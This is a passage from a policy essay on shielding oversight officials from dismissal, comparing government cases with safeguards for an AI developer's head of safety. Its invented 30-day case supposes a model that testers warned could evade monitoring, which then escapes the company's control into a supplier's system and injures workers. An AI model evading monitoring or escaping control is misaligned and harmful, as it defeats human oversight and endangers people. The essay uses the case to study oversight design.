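Trump has since filled some of the posts. Democrats criticised his choice for Veterans Affairs, Cheryl Mason, because she had been a senior adviser to the department's secretary. He also replaced three acting inspectors general, which the law allows if the replacement already works in an inspector general's office. Among those replaced was René Rocque at the Education Department, who had told Congress that officials were stonewalling an investigation into staff cuts. This does not prove that Trump replaced Rocque for speaking, but Congress had received the warning before the replacement.

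### When someone else has to consent

The rule protecting the director of Voice of America, a government-funded international broadcaster, has held so far. Congress required an advisory board to approve the removal of broadcasting network heads after an earlier official dismissed several of them. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to move the director, Michael Abramowitz, to a job in North Carolina and, when he declined, told him he was being removed. The board had not approved his removal and could not do so, because Trump had dismissed six of its seven members and left their seats empty.

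The conservative outlet RedState reports in *You're Fired! Not So Fast, Says DC Circuit in Voice of America* (2026) that in November 2026 a federal appeals court unanimously upheld an order preventing the administration from removing Abramowitz, Voice of America's director, without the board's approval. The judges reasoned that the president still has ultimate control because he can remove the board's members. He would probably have to appoint new members and get the Senate to confirm them before he could remove Abramowitz.

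Shira Perlmutter, who runs the U.S. Copyright Office, has also kept her post for now. The Trump administration dismissed her a day after she gave Congress a report on AI and copyright. Two appeals judges concluded that only a Senate-confirmed Librarian of Congress can remove her, and the Supreme Court declined to let Trump remove her while the case continues. CBS News' *Supreme Court says nation's top copyright official can keep job for now* reports that the Court did not rule on the merits.

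A rule that requires a good reason for dismissal can also help, but the help may come late. In October 2026 a judge found that the Justice Department had unlawfully fired Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor. He ordered back pay for the roughly five months before she took another job, according to CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*. By the time of the ruling, she had been out of the office for more than a year. Back pay compensates the employee but does not restore the oversight she provided. Other courts are still deciding whether Congress can limit such dismissals at all.

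Most of these disputes are about the president's constitutional control over the executive branch. A company's managers have no such power, so a legislature could restrict how an AI developer dismisses its head of safety without facing this objection, though the owners would surely raise others.

### How the protections compare

The table lists the known effects of each protection in these cases. A protection may also have deterred someone without leaving evidence.

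| Protection | What it prevented | What it only revealed | Does it suit a private developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before removal | Nothing in January 2025 | That the president had skipped a legal step | Yes, if a dismissal has no effect without notice |
| Direct reporting line | No known harm | Stonewalling at the Education Department | Yes, with protection from retaliation |
| Ban on interference | Unclear | Alleged pressure on a Boeing unit member | Yes, but it needs a narrow definition and larger fines |
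| Outside approval | The removal of Abramowitz and, for now, Perlmutter | Little; its main effect was to block removals | Better for removals than for appointments |
| Records held elsewhere | Nothing at Boeing, where the committee got them after the crashes | Engineers' warnings and the survey on pressure | Yes, with tight security |

A removal notice would be more useful at a company than in government, because a developer can replace its head of safety without announcing it, whereas the removal of the inspectors general was widely known within days. Notice would also be easier to enforce against a company, because a state can fine it. The statute should specify what happens if the company fails to give notice. For example, the dismissal could have no legal effect, and the company could pay a penalty for each day it keeps the person out of the job.

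A ban on interference is harder to apply to AI developers. A member of the Boeing unit often has to decide whether a part meets a written standard, so pressure to approve it is fairly easy to recognise. An AI tester's conclusions are less settled, and a manager who calls a test unconvincing may be right. A workable ban would cover threats, pay cuts and changes to a written finding without its author's consent, but leave managers free to disagree with the finding.

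Outside approval of appointments suits aviation because the FAA has long experience of judging whether an engineer is qualified. No agreed qualification exists for running a safety team at an AI developer, so a regulator with that power might choose people who share its politics. A narrower rule would require consent only for removals. The consent should come from someone the new owners cannot replace, which rules out most company directors after a takeover. If the approving body sits in the executive branch, a president could remove all its members, as happened with the broadcasting board. With nobody left to consent to a removal, a company might then be stuck with an incompetent head of safety.

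Records held outside the company make it harder to misrepresent what people said before a decision, though they cannot stop the decision itself. At Boeing, the committee depended on a whistleblower for the survey. If companies had to deposit certain records externally, legislators could obtain them without an employee having to take that risk.

### A 30-day case

The following case is invented. An investment group buys a privately held developer in California, and the sale closes on March 1, 2027, which is day 0. On day 10 the new managers dismiss the head of safety, a post that the company's safety framework does not mention. On day 20 they start using a new model inside the company, although two testers have objected in writing that it can evade monitoring. On day 30 the model escapes the company's control and gets into a supplier's warehouse system. A machine there injures two workers,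 which makes the incident reportable.

Under the state laws already passed, a state legislator would learn of the sale from the company's announcement. Nobody would have to report the dismissal. The company's next quarterly summary of risks from internal use would not have to mention the objections, and legislators might never see the summary. New York's AI office would hear of the incident by day 33 and California's emergency office by day 45, and either could then tell legislators. The anonymised annual reports are not due until January 1, 2028 (day 306).

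Suppose lawmakers then added each of these protections separately:

- **Removal notice.** The company must tell the relevant committees' leaders from both parties 30 days before it dismisses its head of safety.
- **Protected line.** Safety staff can tell the same leaders about a dismissal, an overruled objection or an incident, and the company cannot punish them for it.
- **Deposited objections.** If managers go ahead despite a written objection, the company must send it to an outside body by the next day. The body has one more day to tell the committee leaders that the objection exists. It keeps the text sealed until a leader from each party asks to read it or a reportable incident occurs.

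The table gives the day on which those leaders would learn of each event.

| Event | Present law | Removal notice | Protected line | Deposited objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale closes, day 0 | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Head of safety dismissed, day 10 | No set date | Day 10, when the company gives notice | Day 10 at the earliest, if someone reports it | No set date |
| Model enters internal use over objections, day 20 | No set date | No set date | Day 20 at the earliest, if someone reports it | Day 22 |
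| Incident, day 30 | Day 306, without the company's name, unless someone discloses it sooner | Same as present law | Day 30 at the earliest, if someone reports it | Same as present law |

The removal notice would bring the news forward and keep the head of safety in her job for longer. If the managers gave notice on day 10, she would stay until day 40 and be there for both the objections and the incident. The managers could get around this by sending her home on full pay. Reyes raised the same problem about the inspectors general, whom the president could have put on leave during the notice period. A law could require the company to leave her access unchanged or, if it suspects her of misconduct, to give her duties to someone already on the safety staff.

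Committee leaders would also have ten days between the notice and the model's first use to ask who was now in charge of safety and what decisions were pending. None of these protections would let them stop the model. The managers might be more careful if they knew that both parties were watching, although the Boeing evidence gives little reason to expect this.

The protected line could produce the fastest warning and is the only one of the three that could cover the incident, but it is also the least dependable. A tester whose boss has just lost her job may keep quiet, as members of Boeing's unit might have done.

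Depositing the objections is slower but does not require anyone to be brave after the objection is written. It would also preserve the testers' original words. GAO would be a sensible place to keep federal deposits, because the president cannot dismiss its head on his own.

None of the three would get the official incident report to the committee leaders sooner. To do that, the state would have to send them a copy when it received the report. They would then have it on day 33 instead of day 306.

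### What these protections would cost and miss

New owners sometimes have good reasons to replace a head of safety, but committee leaders might leak the notice or use it to attack an owner they already disliked. The company would also pay for a month of unwanted work. A large developer could easily afford that, but the delay could matter if the person was bad at the job.

Thieves would want the deposited objections, since some would describe how to make a model do something dangerous. The body could store the methods separately from the conclusions, but this would make the objections harder to understand. Staff might also file weak objections to protect themselves from blame. If five developers each deposited 40 objections a year, committee leaders would get about four notices a week and might soon stop reading them carefully.

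Managers could avoid a deposit by asking testers to raise concerns by phone, or by adjusting the plan until the testers gave up without a formal objection. They could also keep the head of safety in her post but take away her staff and computing power. That would trigger no notice, and after a year she might have nothing to object to because her team could no longer run the tests.

A company could also avoid a rule that covered only dismissals by getting the head of safety to resign. The notice requirement should therefore apply to any departure from the post, whatever the company calls it, and the head of safety should be able to add her own explanation.

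Finally, the company might make the change before the sale. A seller who thinks a buyer would prefer a less cautious company could replace the head of safety three months before day 0. A protection that began only when ownership changed would not cover that replacement.
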